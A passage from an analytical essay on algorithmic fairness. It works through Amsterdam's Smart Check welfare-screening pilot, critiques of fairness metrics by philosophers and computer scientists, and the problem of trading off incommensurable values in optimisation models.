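The city decided to equalise the third metric, the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged. An unnecessary investigation can be stressful or even traumatic, and the city wanted to spread that burden evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate because it thought that metric focused too much on the efficiency of predictions and too little on the effect on vulnerable groups.

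This argument is reasonable, but it does not favour the city's metric over the false positive rate, which also measures unnecessary investigations. The city's metric divides the number of wrongly flagged applicants by everyone in the group, while the false positive rate divides it by only those who did not need investigating. Suppose the city had reduced the share of non-Dutch applicants wrongly flagged to the Dutch level of 13.70%. Only 40% of non-Dutch applicants did not need investigating, so each of them would have had a 13.70/40, or about 34%, chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for their Dutch counterparts. Equal shares across the two groups would still have left non-Dutch applicants who did not need investigating at greater risk.

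The choice of metric matters less among ordinary applications. If nearly everyone's application is in order, both metrics divide by nearly the same number of people, so their results are almost the same. The choice had its largest effect in the unusual data the city used to develop the model.

### Reweighting the data

In May 2022 the city tested the model on recent applications, with no consequences for the applicants. Besides the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, the city found that people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, and men 14% more likely than women. It also tested its own caseworkers, which organisations rarely do. Unlike the model, they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

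The city then tried to correct the model's bias by nationality through reweighting, which makes some past cases count for more than others during training. In an invented example, caseworkers labelled 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants as worth investigating. If each of the 40 counts as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83, both groups appear to contain 50 such cases. The remaining Western applicants count for less and the remaining non-Western applicants for more, which keeps each group's total at 100. A model trained on this data is less likely to give applicants high scores for features that are common among non-Western applicants. Amsterdam's weights worked in the same direction.

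The correction worked on the test data, where Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same share of wrongful flags. The city did not try to correct other disparities, and some grew. The gap in false discovery rates widened. The model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than everyone else, and that gap widened too.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned officials of a similar problem. Equal treatment of migrants overall, he wrote, would not guarantee equal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in particular postcodes. Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist who reviewed fairness methods for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that a model can satisfy a constraint such as equal selection of men and women in countless ways,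 many of them unrelated to the reason for wanting equality.

### Does reducing one disparity always increase another?

The theorems rule out full equality on every metric, but a model can still become less unequal on all of them. Lighthouse Reports claims more than the theorems show when it compares the city's position to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias under one definition always increases it under another.

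Suppose each group has 100 applicants. With the table's figures rounded, the original model correctly flags 21 Dutch and 35 non-Dutch applicants, and wrongly flags 14 Dutch and 18 non-Dutch applicants. Now suppose better data allow a new model to find 7 more Dutch applications that need investigating and avoid 2 wrongful flags on non-Dutch applicants, with nothing else changed.

| Metric | Gap before | Gap after |
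|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 18 points | 9 points |
| False positive rate | 19 points | 14 points |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 4 points | 2 points |
| False discovery rate | 6 points | 2 points |

Every gap narrows because the new model makes fewer mistakes. In Amsterdam, Lighthouse Reports saw the typical result of a correction that redistributes mistakes without reducing them. Nobody had included parents in the correction, and a different set of weights might have helped them too, so the growing gap for parents was not mathematically inevitable.

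### The pilot

Lighthouse Reports says the live pilot ran from June to August 2023, but according to the city's own accounts it started in April. The model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408 of them, about 26%, according to the city's final evaluation, as cited in Çapkurt (2025), *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG*.

The bias had reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than non-Dutch nationals. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model mainly led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed one. The city's evaluation instead concluded that the model selected applications more effectively than the manual process, and a 2024 project page by Lina Goelzer on Openresearch.amsterdam adds that false positives fell. The model fully replaced the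 caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so neither side could compare the two methods on the same applications.

The city described its bias analysis as inconclusive, and the pilot was small enough that chance could explain the 22% gap. If half of the 408 flags were wrong, and men and women applied in equal numbers, about 112 women and 92 men were wrongly flagged. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in eight. A reliable test for a gap of this size would have needed more than three times as many applications. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months, which would probably have supplied them but would also have meant investigating real people with a model that might be discriminating against them.

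### What went wrong?

The easiest fault to fix was the threshold. About half the cases in the training data were worth investigating, so a score of 0.56 meant a case was only slightly more suspicious than average. The proportion was much lower among new applications. If it was 10% and nothing else had changed, an application with a score of 0.56 would have had only about a 12% chance of needing investigation. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would easily have solved the problem of too many flags.

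A higher threshold would not have explained why the bias changed direction. Chance may account for part of it. The weights may also have overcorrected because the pattern they corrected for in old investigations was weaker or absent among new applicants. More recent and more representative data would have helped with this, for example from a random sample of applications that staff investigated regardless of score.

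The labels were a deeper problem, because the city admitted that staff could interpret "investigation-worthy" subjectively, and a model trained on their judgments can reproduce their prejudices. Biased labels also distort the tests for bias, since every metric in the table except the share flagged is calculated using the labels to identify mistaken flags. If caseworkers had mislabelled about one in ten of the non-Dutch applications that counted as correct flags, and none of the Dutch ones, the difference in false discovery rates would disappear. With slightly more mislabelling, all four metrics would show the model to be unfair to non-Dutch applicants. Clearer instructions and independent second opinions could make the labels more consistent, but staff would still have to judge how odd an application must look before the city may inspect someone's bank account.

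The conflict between metrics did not cause any of these faults, though it might have remained even with perfect labels, representative data and a sensible threshold. It did not make the model flag too many people, and it does not explain the reversal, which appeared on the metric the city had chosen.

### Was the city right to stop?

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot because the city could not exclude bias with certainty. Çapkurt, vice-chair of the city's Personal Data Commission, objects that nobody can ever exclude bias with certainty, and that the city should have asked how much bias is acceptable and how to minimise it.

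Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that ending the pilot also meant returning to caseworkers, whom the city itself had found to be biased. The ethical-AI consultant Jiahao Chen asks why people hold software to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. The city government had made part of this argument a month before it ended the pilot, when it agreed in a letter to the local audit office (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen*, 2023) that bias in human decisions is at least as hard to detect as bias in an algorithm.

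These replies are strong against anyone who rejects the model only because it was biased. The caseworkers' mistakes had fallen more heavily on women and Dutch nationals, the same groups the pilot disadvantaged, so ending the pilot did not clearly make the process fairer. Anke van der Vliet, who campaigns for welfare recipients, accepts that the old process was discriminatory and says she and her colleagues had always said so, but she does not see this as an argument for the model.

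In *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the statistician Andrew Gelman instead proposes giving each good outcome a positive value and each bad one a negative value, choosing the system with the highest total, and compensating the people it misclassifies. He sees nothing wrong with measuring disparities, but advises against calling such measures "fairness", partly because people then expect all of them to be zero.

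Gelman's method would have made explicit a choice hidden in the threshold. If scores are accurate probabilities, a threshold of 0.56 is right only if the harm of an unnecessary investigation is 0.56/0.44, or about 1.3 times, the benefit of detecting a faulty application. If a score of 0.56 really meant a 12% chance that an application was faulty, the city was acting as though the harm were only about a seventh of the benefit, a ratio few officials would have defended if asked to state it.

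Commenters on Gelman's post replied that a single total can hide trade-offs between aims, and that compensation is unrealistic. The city could have afforded it, since paying €100 to each of the 408 people flagged would have cost about €41,000, and the city estimates that it spent €535,000 on the project. It is harder to say whether €100 makes up for a home visit by someone who suspects you of cheating. Compensation would also not stop the city from unnecessarily investigating the same group more often.

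### The Participation Council's objections

The people Smart Check would screen could formally advise the city through the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. City staff presented the plan to the council in late 2021, and in March 2022 it advised the city to stop.

One objection was that the model used year of birth as a sign of risk. The developers removed age and other variables that might introduce bias. The council also feared discriminatory results. A better metric could have helped with this, especially one that covered parents and combinations of characteristics as well as nationality. A larger trial could have shown whether the remaining gaps were real.

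The council also considered the use of personal data disproportionate, because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, about 47 of the 1,582 applications in the pilot would have been fraudulent, and the city processed every applicant's data to find them. The model also looked for honest mistakes, so 3% understates what it might have found. A more accurate model would have improved the balance between intrusion and results, but somebody would still have had to decide how many people's privacy the city may invade to find one fraudulent application. The council and the city could disagree about that even if they accepted the same figures.

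Even a model with no measurable bias would not have resolved the complaint about democratic control. Elisabeth IJmker, an elected city councillor, learned of the project only in March 2023, after years of development, and felt that the city was informing her rather than asking for her vote. She thinks politicians should have debated what counts as bias and when profiling is justified. They could have held that debate before the city built anything.

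The most basic disagreement was about the aim. The Participation Council thought the experiment violated citizens' fundamental rights, and van der Vliet and other advocates wanted the city to deal with rising living costs, burdensome paperwork and its distrust of recipients. De Zwart doubted that it was legitimate to judge people's future behaviour from data about the past. Amnesty International now wants a ban on risk-profiling algorithms in government, as van Trigt reports in *Amnesty International* (2026). Weerts partly sympathises but thinks such systems could work in some cases if organisations build them properly.

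Some of these critics might accept a similar model with a different purpose. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply for it. Such a model would also make mistakes, and the city would still have to choose a fairness metric, but a person wrongly flagged might get an unnecessary letter about benefits instead of a visit from an investigator.

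## What does fairness require that a metric leaves out?

Some objections to Smart Check, such as those to its purpose, did not depend on whether its mistakes affected some groups more than others. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have developed objections like these into general arguments about fairness metrics. Some of these arguments show only that the usual metrics cover too little, which a better model could fix, while others would apply to any metric.

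### Does a fairness metric measure fairness?

Jacobs and Wallach want designers to test a measure for reliability and construct validity. Reliability means consistency. A model that rated teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores was unreliable, since it gave an experienced New York teacher 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Construct validity, which has seven aspects, is whether a measure captures what it should.

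| Aspect of validity | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | A good teacher's score should not jump from 6 to 96 |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole of the thing, and nothing else? | Arrest records include false arrests and omit crimes that led to no arrest |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other sound measures of the same thing? | A teacher scored badly despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents |
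| Discriminant | Does it also pick up something else? | Only 18% of the patients one model selected for extra care were black, because past spending partly reflected access to care |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that did not go into it? | Black and white patients with the same predicted costs were not equally healthy |
| Hypothesis | Does it fit what researchers already know? | Wealthy students have low incomes but good health, so income alone misrepresents their social position |
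| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Teachers whose jobs depended on test scores had a reason to teach to the test |

A fairness metric can fail these tests too. Jacobs and Wallach cite four philosophical conceptions of equal opportunity and think that formulas comparing group rates could express one or two of them at most. Equal opportunity might mean that an employer judges all applicants by the same standard, or that people from poor families had the same chance as others to become qualified. Comparing the hiring rates of qualified men and women is relevant to the first idea, but it doesn't show how anyone became qualified.

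People hold several conflicting conceptions of fairness, and the usual metrics only compare results within a single system, so none of these metrics measures fairness as a whole. This doesn't mean that nobody can measure fairness. Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree and hold that people can measure a contested idea if they state which conception they have chosen. Researchers already measure poverty and democracy this way, although people disagree about what those words mean.

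Reliability is probably the easiest part to improve. If a system wrongly flags 10 of the 50 innocent people in a small group, its underlying false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 33%, so a gap of a few points between this group and another may be due to chance. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* therefore replaces the single number with a statistical test that accounts for group size. The method also gives the smallest disparity an auditor could detect in a group of that size.

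### What do designers leave out of the model?

To work on a component separately, engineers often describe only its inputs and outputs, a practice called abstraction. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue that abstraction can make technical work on fairness ineffective or even dangerous, because much of what makes a decision fair lies outside the component. They describe five "traps", which *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) summarises.

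The framing trap is a failure to model the whole system in which fairness matters. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) gives an example from Kentucky, where judges began to use risk scores in setting bail. White defendants benefited more than black defendants because judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient than judges in mixed urban ones, not because the scores were more biased than the judges. Within each county, both groups benefited about equally. An audit of the scores alone could not have revealed this difference between counties.

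The portability trap is reusing a method in a setting it does not suit, as a bank might by copying a university's aim of equal selection rates. The ripple effect trap is failing to foresee how a technology will change people's behaviour, as when teachers start teaching to the test. The solutionism trap is overlooking that the best remedy may not be technical. In Amsterdam, some advocates wanted less burdensome paperwork rather than a better model.

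The formalism trap is to expect a mathematical definition to capture the full meaning of fairness, which can be procedural, contextual and contestable.

Suppose two firms end up rejecting the same 80 of 100 applicants. One gives reasons and corrects its mistakes when applicants point them out. The other sends a form letter and never replies to questions. The firms have the same confusion matrix, so every metric calculated from it gives them the same result. But the people rejected by the second firm also have a complaint about procedure.

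Context matters because the same gap can be fair in one place and unfair in another. A breast-screening programme that invites only women and a bank that lends only to women have the same gap in selection rates. People can also contest the standard itself. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) warns that a system too inflexible to allow public input may lose its validity.

One reply is that every description leaves something out. De Troya (2025) notes that specialists from different disciplines need abstraction to exchange information, even though it can remove details that matter for social problems. A court also disregards most of the facts of a defendant's life. The problem arises when designers leave out something important, and they can often put it back. The second firm could record how many applicants received reasons, how many appealed and how many appeals succeeded. Selbst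 and colleagues themselves recommend drawing a system's boundaries to include people, which is advice on how to use abstraction rather than a reason to abandon it.

Auditors can also examine how a model reaches its decisions. A hiring model might favour women on one feature and men on another, and still select both for interview at the same rate. To detect this, *Statistical and Structural Approaches* proposes calculating how much each feature contributed to each applicant's score, then training a second model to predict the applicant's sex from those contributions. If its predictions are better than chance, the hiring model treats the two groups differently. The test cannot show whether the difference is justified, because the predictions would also be better than chance if the hiring model rewarded a relevant qualification that more men than women hold.

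Most of this argument shows that current metrics cover too little, but the point about contestability would apply to any metric. An organisation can adopt a formula and revise it when people object, and writing the formula down may make it easier to criticise. But if fairness requires that people can challenge the standard used to judge them, no formula can be final, and calculating one does not give anyone a chance to object.

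### Can a fair decision leave an injustice in place?

Suppose 100 people from well-funded schools and 100 from poorly funded schools apply to a university. Fifty of the first group and 20 of the second are ready for the course. The university correctly identifies these 70 and admits only them. Its error rates are zero in both groups and its predictions are perfectly calibrated, which is possible because the impossibility theorem does not apply when prediction is perfect. The admission rates differ by 30 percentage points, but the university could truthfully say that it admitted everyone who was ready.

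In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2022) uses college admissions to illustrate the limits of what he calls formal algorithmic fairness, which assesses a decision in isolation. Because black and white Americans have unequal educational opportunities, a college that judges everyone by the same academic standard will perpetuate racial inequality. Green argues that injustice often arises before a decision or in its consequences, so a system can do well on metrics that cover only the decision and still preserve or worsen that injustice.

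The political philosopher Iris Marion Young used the term structural injustice for the way ordinary institutions and practices can together keep some groups in a worse position, even if no single person treats them unfairly. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, Kasirzadeh (2022) argues that algorithmic fairness, as currently conceived, does not account for this. The metrics are mostly based on ideals of distributive justice, which concerns who gets what.

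*Beyond "Fairness"* (2021) quotes another criticism, from Hanna and colleagues, that group metrics "deny the hierarchical nature" of social groups. This applies to any metric that records only the size of a gap, because a difference of 10 points counts the same whether it harms a group that employers have long excluded or one they have long favoured. A designer could weight the two cases differently, but would need information about the groups' history to choose the weights.

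*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) defends group metrics. It proposes starting with a theory of how benefits and harms should be distributed, then looking for groups whose actual share deviates from it. Structural injustice is hard to see in an individual case, so comparing groups is a practical way to find it. If, under that theory, a child's school should not affect their chances, the 30-point gap in the example is evidence of injustice, even though the university made no mistakes.

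This is a good reply about distribution, but Young also wanted people to look at who takes part in making decisions. Counting how often an advisory body's advice changed a decision would be more informative than counting the welfare recipients who sit on it. Amsterdam's Participation Council had such members, and the city still went ahead with its pilot against the council's advice. The argument from structural injustice therefore shows that comparing error rates does not measure power, but not that power is impossible to measure.

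Green proposes reducing both the inequalities that precede a decision and the harm to people who receive an unfavourable one. He presents this as an escape from the impossibility theorem, and in part it is. The metrics conflict less as base rates converge, and unequal false positive rates would matter less if a high risk score led to help with getting to court instead of detention. But such reforms can take years, and judges deciding on bail now must still choose which mistakes to risk.

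### Can a model include later effects?

Schwöbel and Remmers (2022), in *The Long Arc of Fairness*, try to model some of these effects mathematically. In what they call dynamic fairness modelling, a decision-maker first states an ethical goal in words, then chooses a way to measure it, and then models how today's decisions will change people's situations later.

Schwöbel and Remmers apply this to European quotas for women on company boards, typically between 30% and 40%. A company could meet its quota at once by appointing more women, but as long as too few women meet the hiring criteria, it will need the quota to maintain that share. Trying to formalise the goal helped Schwöbel and Remmers improve it. They conclude that it should be equal representation that would last without a quota, which directs attention to what prevents women from qualifying and to whether the criteria are sensible.

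They also describe a model of lending by Liu and colleagues. Suppose someone with credit score x has a probability ρ(x) of repaying a loan. Repaying changes the score by c₊ and defaulting changes it by c₋, which is negative. The expected change is then

Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) + c₋(1 − ρ(x))

If repaying a loan adds 75 points to a borrower's credit score and defaulting takes away 150, a borrower with an 80% chance of repaying gains 30 points on average. A borrower with a 60% chance loses 15. A bank that equalised approval rates by lending to many more borrowers with a 60% chance could lower the average score of the group it meant to help. A metric calculated on the day of the decision would show only that approval rates had become equal.

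Looking further ahead can also strengthen the case for intervention. In a model by Heidari and Kleinberg, which Schwöbel and Remmers summarise, children tend to inherit their parents' social position, and the aim is to maximise the number of people who receive an opportunity, such as a college place, and succeed. The best policy includes no affirmative action if only the present generation counts, but it does include some if later generations count too, because helping a disadvantaged person also improves their children's prospects. Data might show how strongly parents' position affects their children, but not how much weight to give people who will live decades from now.

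Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, similarly classifies the feedback loops through which algorithms can amplify bias over time. He also identifies cases in which a fairness constraint makes some subgroups significantly worse off. In another project, he and his colleagues worked with Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, on a system that helps officials reach people who need rental assistance. This is close to the alternative de Zwart suggested in Amsterdam.

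Dynamic models are a strong reply to the complaint that mathematics must stop at the moment of decision, but they require much more knowledge. Liu and colleagues assumed that they knew the function Δ, and Schwöbel and Remmers admit that such functions are difficult to construct. Estimating one by following people for years raises privacy problems. The models also still depend on proxies. Liu and colleagues use a credit score to represent financial well-being, but a borrower might protect her score by skipping meals to make the repayments.

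### Which cases are alike?

The COMPAS dispute showed that "treat like cases alike" gives little guidance until people agree which cases are alike. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021) argue in *Proceed with Caution* that many algorithms nevertheless violate this principle. In their example, a mortgage lender accurately predicts who will default. Applicant A is a single mother whose career has gaps because she lacked affordable childcare. B and C are a couple in a formerly "redlined" district, where lenders used to deny loans to black residents and schools are still underfunded. D has had no comparable disadvantage. Suppose all four have the same risk of default, and the lender rejects them all.

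By its own standard, the lender has treated like cases alike. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach reply that the cases differ, because injustice helped to cause the risk for A, B and C but not for D. A system that represents only the risk cannot account for this difference. Better predictions would not help, because the predictions can already be correct when continuing injustice affects both the applicants' data and their real chances of default.

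Removing race from the data would not solve the problem either, because other features can act as proxies. Formerly redlined neighbourhoods tend to be hotter because they have more paving and fewer trees, so even local temperature might help to predict defaults. The lender would also find it harder to tell how much race had influenced the results. Comparing more detailed groups is an improvement, but equal decisions can still have unequal effects. Being refused a loan may harm a black woman more than a white woman in a similar financial position if other institutions also disadvantage her.

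An engineer could reply that the model should include this background. In the formula for individual fairness, the designer chooses the distance between two people and could place A further from D. The lender could also add 5 points for a career gap caused by lack of childcare. If A and D both have a 76% chance of repayment and the lender requires 80%, only A would then get the loan. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach accept that designers could amend many formal methods to represent similarity better. Their criticism therefore applies to the lender's system and others like it, not to every possible algorithm.

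However, no amount of data on defaults could show that 5 is the right number, because it expresses a judgment about what the lender owes A. Somebody also has to notice that childcare matters, and the next applicant may have a career gap for a reason that nobody anticipated. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach want a person to consider such questions before acting on a prediction, along with options besides yes and no, such as a lower interest rate. In 2021 they assumed that, for the time being, only people could deliberate morally in this way. Language models can now read an applicant's explanation of her career, so software need not be limited to a fixed list of features. The lender would still have to justify using a model to weigh that explanation.

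One can also agree that A has suffered an injustice and still doubt that she should get this loan. If she defaults, she could end up worse off than before. Public childcare might help her more, and it is not obvious that a private lender should bear the cost of past injustice. The argument from like cases shows that any measure of similarity contains moral judgments and that a list of relevant differences may always turn out to be incomplete, but not that similarity is impossible to quantify. Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues, most of whom work for an Italian bank, reach a related conclusion from the developer's side in *Fair Enough?* (2023). They call the demand for fair algorithms nearly meaningless until society decides which groups to protect and which kinds of discrimination are unjust.

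### Would the system be just if the disparity were zero?

Narayanan thinks that asking whether an algorithm's statistics are fair comes close to a category error, which is attributing a property to the wrong kind of thing. On this view, fairness is a property of the whole institution, because what happens to someone also depends on what officials do with a score, whether the person can appeal and why the institution makes such decisions at all. *Fairness Across Fields* (2026) likewise criticises formal definitions for reducing fairness to something one can verify about a system.

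Narayanan suggests imagining that ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS. It might still be unjust to detain people for crimes they have not committed, or to use scores that defendants cannot understand or challenge.

The same test applies to hiring software. Some products assess applicants through recorded video interviews or games that measure how long they wait before popping a virtual balloon. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of no vendor that has allowed an independent audit of whether its scores predict job performance. When journalists tested Retorio, which analyses videos of applicants, the same video scored much higher with a bookshelf added to the background.

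Suppose a tool like this is no better than a lottery and selects 20 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women. These would be the average results:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Would do the job well | 30 | 20 |
| Of these, selected | 6 | 4 |
| Would not do it well | 70 | 80 |
| Of these, selected | 14 | 16 |
| Selection rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| False negative rate | 80% | 80% |

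All three rates are equal, although the base rates differ, because the tool's scores contain no information about the applicants. An audit of these rates would find no disparity, even though the tool is useless. Narayanan also thinks it demeans applicants to make their chances depend on performing for a machine. Employers mostly use such tools to fill low-paid jobs in shops and call centres, and rarely to hire the psychologists and engineers who build them. The usual metrics miss this inequality because they compare people within a single system. Narayanan calls fairness corrections to such tools "a bandage for a bandage", since the tools distract employers from a hiring process that does not work.

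Neither a lack of public evidence nor one test of one product proves that every hiring tool is useless. Narayanan also says that ordinary interviews are not very effective. If so, an employer might lose little by using a lottery. An open lottery would at least mean that applicants don't have to play the balloon game.

Much of what the bias audits leave out could be measured. An employer could check whether scores predict performance, and researchers could compare how often applicants for low-paid and high-paid jobs face automated interviews. Narayanan wants researchers to quantify more, including the cost of human oversight and appeals. His argument is mostly about what researchers should examine, and it does not rule out measuring fairness.

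*Fairness and Machine Learning*, a textbook Narayanan co-wrote, treats existing fairness metrics as diagnostics that can alert people to discrimination, but argues that they should never be constraints for a system to satisfy. In 2016, for example, journalists found that Amazon's free same-day delivery covered more than twice as large a share of white residents as of black residents. The figure drew attention to a problem but could not determine how far Amazon should compensate for a history of segregation, which Narayanan thinks is a question for democratic politics. "Never" seems too strong, though. If people have openly debated how large a gap to allow, a constraint can be a sensible way to carry out their decision.

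A court that detains people on the basis of predictions could know its false positive rate exactly, make that rate equal for every group and give every defendant a proper appeal. Someone could accept all of this and still object that the court has no right to imprison a person for a crime he has not committed.

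## Can different values be put on one scale?

Someone who thinks a court has no right to imprison a person for a crime he has not committed may also think that no reduction in crime could make up for such an imprisonment. Optimisation models usually treat values differently. A model with two aims trades one off against the other at a definite rate, even if nobody chose that rate. Philosophers disagree about whether any such rate can be correct and whether people could avoid having one.

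### How a model sets a price

When the hiring firm used a weight, its rate was explicit. A weight of 0.5 meant the firm would give up half a point of predicted quality to narrow the gap in interview rates by one percentage point. A firm that uses a constraint doesn't state a rate, but the rate can be calculated.

Suppose a benefits office uses software to decide which claims to check, and limits the gap between two groups' false positive rates. The stricter the limit, the more wrong decisions the office makes overall.

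| Largest permitted gap | Fewest wrong decisions | Cost of the last point |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 400 | |
| 4 points | 430 | 30 |
| 3 points | 480 | 50 |

Tightening the limit from 5 points to 4 costs 30 more wrong decisions, so the model in effect prices that point at 30 errors.

The mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange devised a method in the 18th century that finds this price along with the solution. Instead of forbidding a gap larger than t, the modeller charges for it, and looks for the system that minimises

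errors + λ × (gap − t)

The gap in the best solution exceeds the limit if λ is too low and is smaller than it needs to be if λ is too high. The value at which the gap just meets the limit is the Lagrange multiplier. It equals the rate at which errors rise as the limit tightens, so λ = −dE/dt, where E(t) is the smallest possible number of errors under the limit t. If the gap would be below the limit even without the constraint, tightening the limit slightly adds no errors and λ is zero.

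The office could therefore have used a weight instead of a limit. If it counted each point of the gap as 40 errors, the totals for the three rows would be 600, 590 and 600, and it would choose the 4-point gap. Any weight between 30 and 50 would give the same result. (This works because each further point costs more than the one before. Otherwise there may be no weight that matches a given limit.)

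The two methods can lead to different decisions when circumstances change. Suppose next year's claims are harder to judge, and going from 5 points to 4 would cause 300 more errors. An office with a 4-point limit would accept those errors, while an office with a weight of 40 would not. A weight fixes how many extra errors an office will accept to reduce inequality by one point and lets the amount of inequality vary, whereas a limit caps the inequality and lets the number of extra errors vary.

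The multiplier measures how many errors a stricter limit adds, which may differ from how many anyone thinks the added equality is worth. Officials who saw the table and chose 4 points have shown that they would accept 30 more errors for one more point of equality, but not 50 for the next. Officials who chose 4 because another agency did have shown much less about what they would accept. The calculation also doesn't show whether 30 errors is too many.

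Even an explicit weight is hard to interpret when the two quantities have no common unit, as with years of life and the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything). *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model*, by Chen and Hooker, also discusses α-fairness, a family of formulas that gives a clearer rate for trading one person's gain against another's loss. If a worse-off person has utility uᵢ and a better-off person has utility uⱼ, a small gain for the first makes up for a loss (uⱼ/uᵢ)^α times as large for the second. With utilities of 10 and 40, the rate is 1 when α is 0, 4 when α is 1 and 16 when α is 2. Chen and Hooker still see no obvious way to choose α for a particular problem.

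### Values without a common unit

The word "incommensurable" comes from geometry. The Pythagoreans discovered that the ratio of a square's diagonal to its side cannot be written as a ratio of whole numbers. *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (Chang, 2013) retells the legend that the gods or other Pythagoreans drowned the man who made this public. Mathematicians later extended the number system to put both lengths on a single scale, so they were not incommensurable after all.

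Chang calls two values incommensurable if no common unit measures both, and two options incomparable if nobody could rank them even in principle. Kant's contrast between things with a price and things with a dignity is an early claim of incommensurability. But people can often rank things without a common unit. Most people would agree that a wrongful murder conviction is worse than a wrongful parking fine, though they couldn't say how many times worse. A model that only has to pick the best option can work with such a ranking, but incomparable options would be a more serious problem because they have no ranking.

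The best-known argument that such options exist is the small-improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates it with an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which a person could have a successful career as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. With a pay rise as the improvement, the argument runs as follows:

1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical one.
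2. A slightly better-paid legal career is better than the original legal career.
3. The better-paid legal career is still not better than the musical one.
4. The two original careers are therefore not equally good, because if they were, anything better than one would also be better than the other.

No objective function can represent these judgments. If it gives the two careers different numbers, it ranks one above the other, and if it gives them the same number, the smallest rise in legal pay puts that career ahead. Officials could face a similar choice between two systems for finding people who are missing out on benefits. One reads bank records and finds 90 out of every 100 of them, and the other respects their privacy and finds 60. If the officials think neither system is better, an improvement from 90 to 91 in the first is unlikely to change their minds.

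Some philosophers reply that one career is better, or that the two are exactly equal, and the person doesn't know enough to tell. Others, including John Broome, attribute the difficulty to vagueness. It may be indeterminate which career is better, just as it can be indeterminate whether a man is bald even if we know how many hairs he has. Broome has also argued that vagueness rules out incommensurability, but this argument depends on a principle to which other philosophers have found many counterexamples.

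In *The possibility of parity*, Chang (2002) argues that two options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. Mozart and Michelangelo seem neither equally creative nor one more creative than the other. Yet Mozart was clearly more creative than a bad sculptor, and we can imagine a series of slightly better sculptors leading from the bad one to Michelangelo. Chang thinks such a small difference could not turn two comparable artists into incomparable ones, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable. This argument looks worryingly similar to the argument that a man can never become bald by losing one hair at a time.

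Modellers can accommodate most of these views by using a range of weights. Suppose the hiring firm can say only that a point of the gap is worth between 0.5 and 1.5 points of score. The first two swaps improve the objective at every weight in this range, and the fourth makes it worse at every weight. The third improves it only if the weight is above 0.96. The model therefore narrows the choice to 14 men and 6 women or 13 men and 7 women, and a person has to decide between them. If the total score of the selection with 14 men rose by 1 point, the critical weight would be 1.2. That is still within the range, so a person would still have to decide. If Raz is right about such cases, no single weight can represent the firm's values, but a model can still exclude most of the options.

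### Does every choice reveal a rate?

People have to choose even between values that seem to have no common unit, and each choice may seem to reveal an exchange rate between them. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin observes in *Principle, Policy, Procedure* that Britain and the United States give defendants less accurate trials than they could, sometimes simply to save public money. A government that refuses to spend £10 million on a reform that would prevent five wrongful convictions acts as though preventing one were worth less than £2 million. Researchers can also use surveys to ask people for such rates directly.

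This argument describes what people do better than it shows what things are worth. The refusal is consistent with any figure below £2 million, and the government's next decision may make sense only at a higher one. People can also choose an option without judging it better. Some theories of rational choice require only that no other option is better than the one chosen. By that standard, the person in Raz's example may take either career, and we cannot infer an exchange rate between law and music from her choice.

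Raz also argues that refusing to compare can be part of valuing something. If someone offered you a large sum to leave your spouse for a month, you might be indignant. Raz thinks that a person who treats companionship and money as exchangeable is incapable of companionship. He doesn't think companionship is worth more than money, since that would also be a comparison. Chang objects that incomparability should work the same way in both directions, but someone who would refuse to sell a friendship might gladly pay to gain one. She thinks such a person does compare the two and ranks friendship above money, at least up to some high threshold.

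Elizabeth Anderson, another philosopher, thinks that people often have no good reason to compare the total worth of two goods. If you could save your dying mother only by giving up a friendship, she thinks you should ask what you owe to your mother and to your friend. Chang replies that some situations do require a comparison. Organisations with fixed budgets often face them, because money spent on one good purpose is not available for another.

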